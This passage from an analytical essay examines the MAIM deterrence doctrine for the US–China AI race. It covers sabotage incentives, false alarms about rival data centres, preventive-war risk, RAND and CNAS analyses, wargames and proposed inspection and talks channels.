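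Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that states would have the same reasons to sabotage a rival if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. Without agreed steps, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer war once it had lost hope of disrupting or copying the leaders. They argue that MAIM makes mistakes less likely because it combines the threat of sabotage with talks about red lines, graduated responses, and checks such as chips that report their location. As another example of a vague threat that deters, they note that no rival has tested how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response.

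RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives some support to the first part of this reply. Its model starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome less stable. The result depends on the assumed payoffs, so it shows that the incentive could arise without a doctrine, but not how strong it is.

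Hendrycks and Khoja are also right that transparency would help, because inspections that cleared innocent sites would make the remaining warnings more reliable. But their argument works best for a version of MAIM that already has inspections. Until inspections begin, a government that adopts the doctrine has to prepare its sabotage in advance and wait for a reason to use it. The incentive to attack may have existed without the doctrine, but a state with malicious software already inside its rival's data centres can act on a false alarm within hours.

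Better security could push governments towards more violent responses. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that improved surveillance may eventually make covert sabotage infeasible. A state that still wanted to carry out its threat would then have to consider firing missiles at the data centre, at the risk of nuclear war. With the mildest form of sabotage gone, acting on a false alarm would do more harm.

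Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He doesn't expect either to rely on the promise alone, so he also proposes that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI industry. This would make sabotage less rewarding. If dispersal cut the gain from sabotaging a real project from 100 to 20, a rival would need to be about 94 per cent confident that the project was real, up from 75 per cent, to prefer sabotage to doing nothing. But hidden and scattered data centres are much harder to inspect, so a country that follows this advice also looks more suspicious, which may partly offset the reduced incentive to sabotage it.

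### When a government might strike first

How a government interprets a warning also depends on what it already believes about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when a state might start a war to stop the balance of power from shifting against it. According to the paper, the decision is influenced by how the balance is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

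They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The dangerous warning may therefore be one to the leading country that the country in second place is about to catch up. Most of the debate about MAIM assumes instead that the country behind would attack the one in front.

According to passages from the published version quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because the more they convince leaders that AI will transform the world, the more likely those leaders are to attack over it. A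 false belief about the technology could therefore be as dangerous as one about a particular data centre.

Exercises give some idea of how people behave in these situations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's simulated crises, in which participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government procedures where someone would normally check a warning. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that in a strategy game about the AI race, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader. Players risk nothing by starting a war in a game, so such games are better evidence of how a crisis might develop than of how often one would.

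Experts disagree about whether a faster AI race would make mistakes more or less likely. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how advanced anyone else is, which a faster, more open race would shorten. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps may be right that a shorter period of uncertainty offers fewer occasions for a false alarm. But a faster race also shortens the lead time, so a government that needs five months to confirm a warning and respond would have to act on more warnings before confirming them.

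CNAS doubts that a country will reach AGI at a clear moment. It describes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that these phases could blur together if nobody can observe the transitions. It also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. Delaney makes the related point that the size of the gap between the two countries matters more than which one reaches a threshold first. If both are right, a report that a rival has "reached AGI" would be alarming only if it came with evidence of a large and growing lead.

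The think tank wants American officials to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI project, to find out when and how they could act. The exercise would be more useful if it included some false warnings and the players didn't know which they were. The think tank also reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Either government could use that channel to ask about a suspicious site before doing anything else.
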